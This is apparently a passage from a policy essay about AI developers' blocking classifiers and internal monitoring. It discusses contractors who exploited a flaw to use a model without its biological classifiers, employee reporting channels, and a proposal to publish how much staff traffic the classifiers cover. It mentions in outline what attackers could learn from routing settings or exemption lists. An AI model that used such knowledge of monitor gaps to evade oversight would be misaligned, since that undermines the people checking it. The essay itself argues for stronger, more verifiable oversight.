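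Casar also points out that the earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure may therefore have done more to uncover the incidents than any outside inspector did. If so, Anthropic is realistic in hoping that its account of the contractors' lapse would prompt other developers to look for the same gap.

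A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena. A British House of Commons committee received a firmer refusal when it asked about the redactions in METR's November assessment. On 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

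The committee asked for some of Anthropic's most valuable commercial information, so the refusal is understandable. A refusal would be harder to defend if a legislator asked only how many employees can use a model without its biological classifiers.

### What employees can report

Employees can run the simplest check themselves, but they need somewhere to report the result. Anthropic lists three channels for them: an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

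An engineer who saw a colleague asking Claude how to spread a pathogen could use the emergency system. If an engineer found that a classifier on the office chat tool was off, the choice of channel would depend on what Anthropic's risk reports had said. If a report had described that classifier as running, this would be a possible violation, because Anthropic has promised to keep its practice in line with those descriptions or to report the change. If no report had mentioned the tool, the general forum might be the only place to raise the problem. Vague public statements therefore weaken the anonymous channel, because they give employees less to hold the company to.

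Reports made through any of the three channels go to the company. An employee who thinks managers have ignored a report may go to the authorities, with legal protection in some cases. Anthropic's description of the channels says they are for employees and doesn't mention contractors. However, anyone can report a safety problem by email, and the company pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its classifiers.

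The Next Web reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Such tips depend on luck, but they can reveal problems in systems that no formal reviewer has thought to examine.

### Would totals give away secrets?

Developers have real reasons to keep some of this evidence private. In its October post, Anthropic wrote that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic redacted its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on similar grounds, but removed commercial information only where the public benefit of publishing it was too small to justify the disclosure. The company therefore accepts that a large enough public benefit can outweigh some commercial harm.

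The detailed evidence would often fail that test. An attacker could use routing settings to choose which tool to target, and a list of exemptions to find the employees whose logins are most worth stealing. Transcripts of test requests might contain dangerous biological information. An outside evaluator can review all of this in confidence, and the public doesn't need it.

Totals are different. Suppose a company published this: "Between July and September, blocking classifiers screened 93 per cent of employees' requests and 99 per cent of contractors'. At the end of September, 180 people held exemptions. An outside tester tried every internal tool and found two without a classifier. We have fixed both."

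A thief would learn that a classifier still screens what most stolen logins give access to, which would deter theft more than help it. The figures don't reveal how the company trains its models or how much computing power it has, and no rival could use them to build a better model. But raw numbers of requests could show how heavily researchers use AI, so percentages are safer. A breakdown by model could also reveal an unannounced model. If only three people can use a version, "fewer than 20" protects them better than the exact number.

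Disclosure is hardest when the figures are bad. A company that discovers that 40 per cent of its staff traffic has no classifier would be unwise to announce it that day, but it could fix the fault first and publish afterwards, as Anthropic did with its contractors. It would then risk only embarrassment and perhaps legal exposure, which are not security reasons for silence.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already published figures on how much internal traffic their monitors cover. The share of staff requests that pass through a blocking classifier is a comparable figure and seems no more sensitive.

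Such a figure would also avoid a problem with most outside assessment of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing companies' claims about loss of control, because the science is young and companies don't make standard claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Measuring a classifier's coverage needs no new science. Once the company defines who counts as staff, which tools it includes and what counts as blocking, an evaluator can compare the total with the logs and send test requests through each tool. If a company can't produce the figure, it probably doesn't know which of its staff its classifiers cover.
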